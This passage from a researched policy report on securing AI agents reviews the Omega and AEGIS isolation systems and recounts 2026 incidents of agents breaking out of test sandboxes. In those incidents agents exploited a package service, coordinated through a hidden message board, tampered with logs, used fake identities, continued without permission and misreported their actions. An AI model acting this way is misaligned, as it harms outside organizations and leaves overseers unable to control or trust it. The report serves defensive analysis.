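Researchers have already built systems that separate the policy from the agent. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Omega. It assumes a more powerful attacker than most agencies do, one who controls the cloud provider's machines, including the operating system, network and storage, and may also exploit weaknesses in the model.

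Cloud providers offer a partial defense, the confidential virtual machine, which uses the processor to encrypt a customer's memory so that the provider can't read it. But by default, all the code inside has the same privileges, so a hijacked agent could attack the policy check running next to it. The agency could give each agent its own confidential machine, but that is slow and wasteful. One took about 18 seconds to start, and the AMD processors that the team used allow only about 500 per computer. In a simulation with 10,000 agents and a million prompts, one percent of requests waited more than 38 seconds for their turn.

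Omega puts many agents in one confidential machine and uses the processor's privilege levels to separate them from the software that controls them. A small monitor runs at the top level and sets the boundaries. The next level holds the orchestrator, which applies policy, and the software that handles storage and communication. The agents and the language model run at the bottom level and can't read or change the memory of the levels above.

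An agent at the bottom level has no direct access to the network or storage, so its calls to tools and other agents go through the orchestrator, which checks each call against the policy and forwards or blocks it. In the team's example, one agent fetches market data and passes it to a second agent for analysis. Two lines of policy allow the first agent to call only the data-fetching tool and the second agent. If the first agent were hijacked, it could still send misleading data to the second, but it couldn't email the data to an outside party.

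The orchestrator also logs actions and policy decisions. Omega encrypts the log entries and keeps them on ordinary, untrusted storage. Each entry includes a counter that exposes attempts to substitute an older copy. The provider can't read the entries or alter them undetected, but Bodea and colleagues don't claim that Omega stops a provider from shutting the service down.

Before sending any data, a user can ask for *attestation*, a signed report rooted in the hardware that shows which software is running. Omega extends the report to the model, the agent's code and the policy. To save time, it measures only once the parts that rarely change. An agency that ran an open model this way could prove which model had produced an answer, which it can't do with a model rented through an API. The report doesn't show that the model is safe. A model with the expected fingerprint can still follow an instruction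 hidden in white text, and then only the policy on tool calls can block the resulting action.

The team built Omega on AMD processors and Nvidia H100 chips and tested its policy system on MCP-SecBench, a set of attacks on agents that use tools. They report that it stopped a range of attacks, that performance matched an unprotected system, and that messages between agents took less than a tenth as long as they would between separate confidential machines. These results are encouraging, but they come from Omega's designers, and the security tests used attacks that were already documented.

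Omega's threat model excludes physical attacks on the hardware. It also excludes side channels, which reveal secrets through effects such as timing, so the problem Lampson described remains. It assumes that a component behaves as expected once Omega has checked it. The orchestrator makes the access decision, not the small monitor. An agency would need to examine the orchestrator, and the policy compiler and communication software around it, before it could say that Omega met Anderson's third requirement.

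### AEGIS: watching agents on scientific computers

Omega controls an agent that can reach the outside only through Omega. This restriction is hard to impose on scientists who share a supercomputer, because their programs need files, tools and network connections. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, which is designed for these machines. The paper also uses the word "attestation", but for evidence about what an agent does rather than which software it runs.

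The threat they consider is a "hijacked authorized agent", which has a real user's credentials but follows an attacker's instructions. It may have access to all the user's projects, and it can send data out inside its normal encrypted messages to the company that hosts its model. The attacker can plant text in shared files or compromise a tool, but has no administrator rights and doesn't control the job scheduler, the monitoring software or the model provider.

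Each agent starts with a profile of what its task allows, including the files it may open, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may run and the amount of data it may send. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the agent's job. A probe in each computer's operating system records the agent's file accesses, network connections and programs. Every second, the probe sends a signed bundle of this evidence to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. AEGIS slows the agent down for a minor violation. For more serious ones, it removes file access, suspends the job, or ends the job and revokes its credentials.

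The verifier also compares agents with one another. If one agent writes a file and another reads it soon afterward, AEGIS raises an alert unless the profiles allow the exchange. Otherwise, two hijacked agents could split a theft, with one collecting the data and the other sending it out.

The team ran four attacks three times each on a single 256-core machine. The attacks used a poisoned shared file, a temporary folder shared with another user's job, a compromised tool and a pair of cooperating agents. AEGIS detected all of them, with a median detection time of about half a second. The team launched each attack midway through a reporting interval, so detection took half the interval. When reports came every ten seconds, it took five seconds.

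AEGIS therefore detects a violation after it has begun. In the four attacks, 50 to 519 bytes leaked before detection. That is trivial for a climate dataset, but 519 bytes can hold 57 nine-digit identity numbers. A gateway that holds each request until access is decided would suit the benefits agency better, with something like AEGIS behind it to catch what the gateway misses.

The verifier used about 0.04 percent of the processor at the one-second interval. In worst-case tests that did nothing but open or read files, the probe slowed opening by 24 percent and reading by 28 percent. The team estimated an overhead of about 4 percent for 500 agents, based on a controlled study rather than a working cluster.

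In the tests, AEGIS's protection also depended on which checks its profile included. When the team removed one of four specialized checks, AEGIS missed the attack that check was meant to catch. With only a basic list of permitted paths, it missed all four attacks. AEGIS turns off one of the specialized checks by default, the one that looks for known patterns of injected text. In the controlled test, the compromised tool got past the other checks.

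AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows with 42 actions. Li and colleagues are careful to say that this doesn't rule them out, and a rough calculation shows why. When an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence:

3 / 42 ≈ 7%

Users would soon abandon a system that blocked legitimate work 7 percent of the time. The real rate may be far lower, but a test of 42 actions is too small to show that. The team also did not test an attacker who knows the profile and stays within it, for example by leaking a little data each day within the agent's allowance for messages to its model.

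### Letting a model make the decision

Contrary to NIST's tenet, the zero trust proposal Agentic-ZTA has language models make the access decision. It addresses a real problem, since people can't write rules for tasks they haven't foreseen and they get tired of approving requests. A model could notice that a summary addressed to an outside doctor includes the claimant's bank details, which a rule about approved addresses would miss.

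Accuracy that sounds excellent may still be too low for this job. Suppose a model makes the right decision 99 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent. Over 200 requests, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Some of those mistakes would be refusals, which are annoying but safe. But the calculation understates the risk because it assumes average requests, while an attacker tries different wordings until one works and then reuses it. The 90 percent success rate in the filings to NIST concerned defenses against injection and jailbreaks, not access decisions, but a model that reads an attacker's text before deciding on access faces the same kind of attack.

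Using a model to decide access also slows the agent, which has to wait for each answer. At one second per decision, 200 decisions would add more than three minutes to a task. AEGIS's verifier, which applies written constraints, took an average of 0.06 milliseconds to analyze a whole attack. A delay of a few minutes might be acceptable for a disability claim. A more serious objection is that an auditor has no rule to read, and a claimant whose file went to the wrong person deserves a better explanation than that a model judged the access acceptable.

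An agency can get some of the benefit by letting the model refuse requests but never approve one that the rule forbids:

allow ⇔ the written rule permits it and the model doesn't object

An attacker who fools this model gains only what the rule already allowed. But the extra check causes some refusals that nobody can predict, so the combined decision still isn't deterministic.

AEGIS has an option that fits the tenet better, in which a language model drafts the profile from a description of the task before the agent starts, and ordinary software then enforces it. Li and colleagues recommend that a person review the draft where security matters most. For the benefits agency, the draft might allow access to the medical evidence in one claim and the address of that claim's reviewer. The policy service would reject anything in the draft that exceeded the caseworker's permissions. The model should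 receive only the caseworker's request and never the doctor's letter, because hidden text in the letter could influence the draft.

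## April to October 2026: AI agents reach systems they were not authorized to reach, and the agencies respond

The Omega and AEGIS papers report tests against attacks that each system's developers chose. In 2026 AI companies also found, mostly by accident, that their own agents had crossed boundaries nobody had planned to attack. During training and testing, agents got into an AI hosting platform, a security company and a government health portal, among other systems whose owners had never agreed to take part in a test.

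### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, requires a model to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct access to the internet. The agents could reach one internal service, which could fetch software packages from the internet for them to install.

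OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got past this boundary by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service, then reached the internet through it and searched other companies' systems for answers to their tasks. The service was another confused deputy, because it had internet access for a legitimate reason and the agents took advantage of that access.

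On July 11 the agents began running their own code on servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

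OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they left messages for one another in the package service, much as Lampson's programs used file locks to communicate. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's servers because its task didn't authorize that, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Some agents read the messages and refused to join in.

Hugging Face's security team detected the activity on its own servers, stopped it and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led to its investigation on July 19, eight days after the agents first got in. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

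OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. The agents first reached the internet on May 26, and an internal team noticed some of this activity within days. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to the agents' message board, but the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. In early July the security team rebuilt the package service after an outage. The rebuild incidentally erased the messages, but the people in charge didn't understand how the agents had been using the messages. The agents were back on the internet on July 8, the date OpenAI gives for the rebuild. OpenAI took 55 days from May 26 to work out what was going on.

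OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on this evaluation. OpenAI says the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That claim may be true, but the company improved its monitoring with hindsight from the investigation, so the comparison probably makes the monitoring look better than it is.

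The difficulty of the tasks also contributed to the incident. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their environment. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) as of security.

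Much of this account comes from OpenAI. Two evaluators from METR, an independent testing organization, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they mark. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the same work that about 1,200 agents took part in the messaging and that some tried to tamper with logs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the evaluators to examine only July 7 to 13. That period leaves out the missed warnings in May and June and the later break-in at OpenAI.

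### Anthropic's three breached organizations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems. The six runs involved three organizations, and the earliest case dated from April.

Anthropic and an outside testing company, Irregular, had misunderstood each other, and the test machines had live internet access that both companies believed was off. The agents therefore had no boundary to defeat. Anthropic had told each model in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet, which gave the model a false reason to treat any real company it came across as part of the exercise.

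Three different models were involved:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose domain name matched that of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually acknowledged that the system was real, and it carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, including one at a security company, and the model used credentials from there to go further. Its reasoning had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was still in a simulation.
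- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic found the cases on July 23 and 24, about three months after the first one occurred. It notified the three organizations on July 27. By the end of the month it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. The registry's security systems had removed the malicious package by themselves.

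Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the research model, which stopped when the evidence changed. It is harder to accept for Opus 4.7, because correcting its false belief about the simulation did not stop the attack in any of the four runs. Anthropic also notes that the incidents were isolated and not a controlled comparison, so they can't show that its newer models are safer.

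### The training run of September 20

By September OpenAI had added monitoring and stricter network controls, and the next agent to bypass its network restrictions did much less damage. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes a training task in which an agent had to identify the author of a blog post. OpenAI had given the agent a stored copy of the web and intended it to have no live access.

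When its search tool returned nothing useful, the agent guessed that the question came from a public benchmark and looked for the answer there. It then tested its network access. A proxy blocked its direct request to a public chatbot, but the agent found a gap in the network filtering and reached the chatbot that way. After a trial question worked, it sent the chatbot 18 more, four of which asked for other ways to reach the web.

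In this case the boundary blocked the obvious route but was incomplete. OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". It also said the training reward already penalized this behavior, so the penalty had not been enough to prevent it.

According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the system that should have shut the run down automatically failed. Staff were unsure whether to stop the run, and did so by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that for the most severe alerts it expected responders to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert was one of those, the response took about five times as long as OpenAI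 expected.

OpenAI permanently ended that run. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further.

### The Medicare portal and other late notices

Some organizations learned late that an agent had been in their systems. TechRadar lists Services Australia's Medicare portal among the places OpenAI's agents reached, and says OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. It doesn't say which boundary should have kept the agent out, so the case is evidence of late notification but doesn't explain how the breach happened.

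Other incidents also took months to detect or confirm. Anthropic said that one of its models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18 and that nobody detected it for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Agents also reached US State Department forms, so the federal government has been affected too.

An organization that keeps logs for 90 days and learns of a breach 84 days after it began has six days to save the earliest evidence. Federal agencies should have more time once they meet M-26-14, which requires a year of retrievable logs, but most of the organizations that agents have reached are not federal agencies.

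### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well frontier models can attack a simulated network. In July it ran seven models through one such challenge 122 times, deliberately leaving internet access open. AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions across its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two across its 35.

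In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said it was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block requests and outputs useful for hacking, and had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. OpenAI says AISI meant to authorize attacks only on the simulated network, but didn't tell the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within its intended scope.

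The agents' unsanctioned activity ran from July 25 to July 28, when AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI had no monitoring designed to track the test in real time. Staff shut down every run within about an hour of the alert.

The 122 runs weren't independent, because most of the activity came from one agent's sustained effort and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The 8 percent figure (10 of 122 runs) is therefore a poor estimate of the failure rate even for another test under the same conditions, and it is of very little use for predicting how an agent that summarizes medical files would behave.

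A later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, attempted similar attacks in simulation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites independent evaluations, described in OpenAI's system card, in which Astra targeted the maintainers of public software projects and created fake identities. Sometimes it asked for permission and then continued without receiving it, which is a good reason to have a gateway enforce human approval instead of relying on the agent to wait.

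OpenAI's own results seem to show the opposite. The same system card says that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model is less likely to get around controls or take excessive access in realistic workplace settings.

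Both sets of results could be right, since a model might behave better in ordinary work and worse on a hard hacking task. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model may recognize a test and behave differently because of it. This could bias results in either direction, since the model might act more carefully because it is being evaluated or more recklessly because it thinks nothing is real.

Tests like AISI's can show that a model is able to do something and sometimes will, but not how often it would do so in a deployed system with different tasks, tools and safeguards. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

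A hundredfold drop is large, but whether it is enough depends on where the rate started and how often the agent runs. Suppose a model misbehaved in 10 percent of tasks without safeguards. With them, it would do so in

10% ÷ 100 = 0.1%

of tasks. An agency with 200 tasks a day would then see one case every five days on average. The starting figure is invented, and it is probably much too high for routine office work.

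### Which controls address these failures

These were mostly training or evaluation systems, which run without many of the protections that customers get. None of the cases shows that a FedRAMP-certified service failed. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident didn't affect customer data, and Anthropic says its tests ran on infrastructure with no access to such data. SP 800-53 didn't bind either company in its private research, and it doesn't apply to a British government institute. But an agency can make the same mistakes with its own agents, so the section below matches each mistake to the controls that address it. These matches are an inference from the text of the controls.

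| What went wrong | Where | Relevant controls | In the moderate baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody set a boundary | AISI's July test | SC-7(5) Deny by default; AC-6 Least privilege | Yes |
| A boundary was off by mistake | Anthropic | CM-6 Configuration settings; SA-9 External system services | Yes |
| A boundary had a gap | OpenAI, September 20 | SC-7(5); CA-8 Penetration testing | SC-7(5) only |
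| Agents broke through a boundary | Hugging Face | SC-3 Security function isolation; AC-25 Reference monitor | No |
| Agents communicated without permission | Hugging Face, AISI | AC-4 Information flow enforcement; SC-31 Covert channel analysis | AC-4 only |
| Staff noticed late or misjudged an alert | Hugging Face, Anthropic, AISI | SI-4 System monitoring; IR-4 Incident handling | Yes |
| An automatic stop failed | OpenAI, September 20 | IR-4(5) Automatic disabling of system | No |
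| Victims heard late | Medicare portal and others | IR-6 Incident reporting | Yes |

Controls in the moderate baseline cover most of the failures that came from carelessness. An agency that had applied CM-6 and SA-9 properly would have checked what its contractor's machines could reach before testing started. Anthropic similarly says that careful checks of every internet path would have helped reveal the problem sooner in its own case.

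The Hugging Face break-in is harder to prevent with the default controls, because a patching program can't fix a flaw that nobody knows about. SC-3 would have been a reason not to make a general package service part of the boundary, since such a service does many jobs unrelated to security. The service was also far too large to analyze completely, so it would have failed Anderson's third requirement.

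IR-6 is a weaker match than the table suggests. It requires staff to report suspected incidents to their own organization and to the authorities that organization names. An agency could meet the control without telling the outside company whose system its agent had entered.

### The Key Practices of October 16

NIST, the NSA and CISA responded on October 16 with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. It contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say the practices may also suit organizations that deploy such agents. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices draw on SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to incident response, and on the NIST AI center's experience testing frontier models.

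The agencies define a *control incident* as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers only those, stated or implied, that set the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. A *near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

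A control incident differs from a cybersecurity incident as defined in statute. The National Law Review explains that the system is the target in a cybersecurity incident and the source in a control incident. One event can be both, as in July, when OpenAI had a control incident and Hugging Face had an ordinary intrusion.

Including implied limits makes the definition much broader. AISI never told its agents not to deceive strangers, and Anthropic's prompt did not limit where the model could look for its answer. If the definition covered only written rules, it would be unclear whether either organization had a control incident. But people can disagree afterward about what an operator implied, particularly when the task was to break into something.

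An action is *uninstructed* only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The agencies therefore treat actions that result from prompt injection, or from a backdoor someone deliberately built into the model, as instructed. This distinction makes some sense because hijacked agents and uninstructed actions need different fixes. A hijacked agent points to an attacker and a weak defense, while an uninstructed action points to the model's training or its task.

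But an organization often can't tell which kind it has until it investigates, as with the benefits agent's reassigned claim, so it should stop the agent before deciding on the category.

The distinction doesn't fit one case from AISI's tests well, in which an agent tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them. If another company's agent had followed them, its action would have fallen outside the definition because it was instructed, even though no person had wanted it. The planting itself would still have been a control incident for AISI.

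### What the practices require of an operator

The first practice is to apply least privilege to agents. Network access should follow a strict allowlist (a list of permitted destinations, with everything else blocked), and permitted traffic should pass through a monitored gateway. According to The Vanguard USA, operators should watch especially closely the channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or run a model without monitoring. On September 20, OpenAI's agent came fairly close to running a model without monitoring when it consulted an outside chatbot.

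An allowlist alone wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the package service was a destination OpenAI allowed. The agencies seem to have learned from this. They tell operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so every permitted service needs protection from the agents that use it. They also want people and AI systems to attack the controls before an operator relies on them.

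Operators should decide in advance when to shut agents down. The triggers include unintended activity, a failed control, and a monitor that stops working or shows signs of tampering. The affected run should stop automatically, similar agents should pause, and staff should revoke any credentials the agent obtained and remove anything it left behind. An incident at OpenAI on July 19 showed why these steps are needed. Another internal model found key material from the earlier agents' activity and used it to create a new administrator credential.

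Before restarting, the operator should confirm that the monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work. It can replay the incident to check whether the new controls would have caught it. Senior leaders must be satisfied with the remaining risk before a run starts or resumes, a decision somewhat like an authorization to operate.

The practices on evidence go further than ordinary federal logging rules. They cover the model's weights, intermediate versions saved during training, the test environment, network logs, the agent's reasoning and actions that a control rejected. Rejected actions are easy to overlook because they have no effect, but they may be an operator's earliest warning. The agent on September 20 made several failed attempts before it got through. People should verify the key facts, with help from models outside the family under investigation.

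For training only, the agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", meaning recovery procedures that neither reinforce the original behavior nor make future misbehavior harder to detect. They recommend this because a model that is penalized each time a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor instead of the behavior. Nobody yet has a reliable way to check that a particular procedure is training-safe.

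The agencies link the practices to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so an agency that wants to include the practices in a security plan has to work out the matching SP 800-53 controls.

### The organizations that agents reached

The main published criticism is that the agencies wrote the document for the labs and overlooked the labs' victims. In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. None of the affected organizations was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so none belonged to the document's main audience.

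He also objects to the exclusion of prompt injection, because a company whose systems an agent has damaged needs to respond no matter who gave the instruction. He notes that the practices cover revoking only the credentials the lab controls. The victim must find and cancel any access the agent gained to its systems, and look for software or accounts the agent left there.

The criticism is partly unfair. Under the eighth practice, labs should notify the organizations whose systems their agents compromised, including any that an agent only passed through to reach another target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. A victim can also already treat the event as an intrusion and follow existing guidance, as the executive recommends. His company sells security services to the kind of organization he says the agencies neglected. But he is right that a voluntary practice can't make a lab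 give notice promptly, and 84 days is a long time to wait.

NIST doesn't appear to have answered him directly, but its plans address some of the same issues. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST intends to update SP 800-61 for AI. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions that cause harm. Advice for organizations harmed by somebody else's agent would fit naturally in the second part.

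The road map followed a May workshop with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants had already identified weak notification terms in contracts as a problem, along with difficulties in revoking agents' credentials and preserving evidence. The benefits agency's contract could require its model provider to report any relevant incident within a few days.

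A contract doesn't help an organization that has no dealings with the lab, which may describe many of the companies that agents reached in 2026. A Senate bill would require security incidents to be reported within 72 hours, but only by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon, according to The Vanguard USA.

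## Late 2026: the dispute over whether outside enforcement can contain a model

Many of the companies and advocacy groups that answered NIST's questions about AI agents in 2026 wanted some enforcement outside the model. It is less clear whether outside enforcement would be enough, and that year's incidents support both sides. Most of the failures involved boundaries that were missing, misconfigured or incomplete, which better engineering can fix. But in July OpenAI's agents got through one boundary by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

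### The case for separation

A gateway set to withhold a claimant's file will withhold it whether the agent asked by mistake, followed a hidden instruction or was trying to get around the rules. The agency therefore doesn't need to know what the model intends and can test the gateway without understanding the model. An assessor could send 10,000 forbidden requests, check that the gateway blocks every one, and read the rule to see why. The same test would reveal much less about a model, because a model that refuses 10,000 requests may agree to the next one if the wording changes.

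Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made this argument in its response to NIST. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* describes a "security box" of deterministic controls outside the agent that all its interactions with the outside world must pass through. Developers can tell a language model to respect a boundary, but AWS says the model can't reliably enforce one. AWS also says that nobody can bypass the box by manipulating the model.

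AWS sells outside enforcement through Bedrock AgentCore, which runs agents in isolated virtual machines and checks their tool calls at a gateway. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, point out that a firm whose design became the NIST standard would gain a lasting advantage over rivals that had to build to it. Even a voluntary standard could have this effect, because courts, insurers and procurement offices are likely to adopt it as their benchmark. Wallsten and Oh Lam don't think this is a major problem yet, since the firms that wrote to NIST sell many different parts of an agent system.

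The argument also has supporters who don't sell such a product. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a policy organization concerned with large-scale risks from AI. He wants deterministic controls outside the model to come first, since such a layer "cannot be deceived because it does not reason". He thinks one AI supervising another can help, but a model that can deceive people might also deceive its supervisor.

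Testers at the chipmaker NVIDIA, which promotes its own sandbox for agents, spent six months attacking AI agents. According to NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, attackers routinely get past defenses that rely on prompts or on a second model acting as judge.

AWS's claim holds only if the box covers every route out of the agent, applies the right policy and works as designed. Even then, the box can block only what the policy forbids.

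### Permitted actions that add up to harm

Suppose the benefits agency lets its agent read medical evidence, correct claimants' mailing addresses and send letters. Each permission is reasonable for an agent that handles claims, but an agent with all three could, without breaking a rule, send someone's medical history to an address it has just entered.

Mallah compares an agent like this to an insider who gradually accumulates data, credentials and influence. Ordinary security tests look for forbidden actions, so they would miss such an agent. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal definitions of an incident don't fit cases where an authorized agent causes harm.

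The best reply is to write the combination into the policy. Schneider's theorem allows rules that depend on earlier steps, so the gateway could hold any letter containing medical evidence if the agent had changed the address in the past 30 days.

A blunter solution is to withhold one of the permissions. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) covers guidance by specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organization. They advise against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in any one agent. The benefits agent has all three, because it reads medical files and doctors' letters and sends email. The agency could divide the work so that the agent reading the letters can't send anything. It would still have to check the summaries that agent passes to the one sending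 email, since hidden text in a letter might influence them.

Somebody also has to think of the dangerous combinations. An agent with 30 permitted actions has

30 × 29 ÷ 2 = 435

possible pairs and 4,060 possible sets of three, and few agencies will review them all. A general limit, such as a maximum number of files per day, reduces the harm from combinations nobody has thought of, but it also gets in the way when a large batch of claims arrives.

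### Channels the gateway doesn't see

The confinement problem, described in 1973, applies here because a gateway can't block a message it can't identify as a message. In his Help Net Security interview, Thakker doubts that network controls can solve this problem, because approving a website doesn't make everything people can write on it trustworthy. He thinks inspecting the traffic is worthwhile but wouldn't rely on it to catch every injected instruction.

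Defenders of separation can answer that the agency should limit what goes into the model. In Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails* (2026), Madhu Shashanka, chief scientist at the data security company Concentric AI, says that an agent can't leak a file it can't read. The specialists from AWS and SANS similarly want the system to apply the user's permissions when it searches for records, before any text reaches the model.

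This is a strength of outside enforcement, because it protects against channels that nobody has discovered. It can't protect the file the agent needs for its work. But if the agent can open only one claimant's medical evidence during a task, that is the most it can leak from the database during that task.

The limit is less reassuring when thousands of agents run at once and can pass information to one another. Mallah argues that monitoring each agent separately can't reveal coordination among them, and that nobody has a validated method for detecting it.

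### Policies that allow too much

In April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running on a Claude model, deleted a company's production database and its backups after encountering a credential mismatch. SC Media's *6 ways teams can leverage zero-trust to manage AI agents* presents this as a case of an ordinary agent with too much access. If so, a gateway that enforced the same permissions perfectly would have allowed the deletion.

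NVIDIA's testers found a similar mistake more often than any other. Companies had given agents individual users' credentials, then let anyone authorized on the internal network instruct those agents.

Even if a rule outside the model is too broad, an auditor can read it, and engineers can correct it once for every agent. AWS uses a policy language called Cedar and says it has formally verified the enforcement, meaning it has proved mathematically that the software meets its specification. But such a proof can't show that the agency specified the right thing. AWS also lets teams describe a policy in ordinary language and review the Cedar version that a model writes, so a careless review would in effect let one model write the rules for others.

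Because some policies will be wrong, agencies should also plan to undo the damage. In guidance issued in May, CISA, the NSA and their partners told organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", according to the newsletter TinyFish. Backups that the agent's credentials couldn't reach would have let the company restore its database. A backup can't undo the leak of a medical file, so an agency should be stricter about what its agent can send than about what it can edit.

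### Flaws in the enforcement software

The gateway and whatever it runs on are also software. TechRadar's *AI agents are inside the enterprise* argues that companies put both their guardrails and their permission systems inside the same "software trust boundary", where a single flaw in a lower layer might defeat both. Its example is the Model Context Protocol, in which a critical vulnerability, rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity, emerged within eight months of release. The article recommends protection in hardware, though hardware can have flaws too.

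This objection becomes stronger as models improve. A mediocre gateway may reliably contain a model that is bad at finding software flaws but fail to contain its successor, even if the gateway's code hasn't changed. An agency that switches to a newer model should therefore test its gateway again.

Defenders of separation would make the enforcement software smaller and isolate it better, as Anderson recommended. AWS says it has formally verified key parts of Firecracker, the program that runs AgentCore's virtual machines. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Cognition AI, which makes coding agents, wants virtual machines instead of containers because containers, a lighter form of isolation, share one operating system's core.

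Developers can also use capable models to look for flaws. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape its security boundaries, reach the live internet or contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach. These tests are more demanding than most tests run by people, but Anderson's objection to "tiger teams" still applies, because a better attacker could find flaws these models missed, and that attacker may be the next model the company trains.

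### People who approve too easily

Officials often propose human approval for decisions the rules can't cover. AWS shares NIST's concern about tired approvers and adds that approvers may take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing.

A model can still mislead an attentive approver. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report on why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In OpenAI's tests, the model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes continued a task without asking permission. If the benefits agency used a model like that, a caseworker who read only the agent's description of an email might approve sending something quite different.

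The gateway can solve part of this problem by writing the approval request itself, using the actual recipient and attachment. AWS would also reserve approvals for actions with serious consequences. An organization could gradually allow more autonomy, one type of action at a time, as it gathers evidence about what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. This seems sensible, but the evidence is about a particular model, and AWS acknowledges that an update can change how a model behaves.

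Mallah's longer-term worry is that an organization may keep the authority to shut down its agents but lose the staff who could do the work without them. If no one at the benefits agency has summarized medical evidence in two years, an official who suspects a problem may hesitate to stop the agent because claimants would have to wait for their money.

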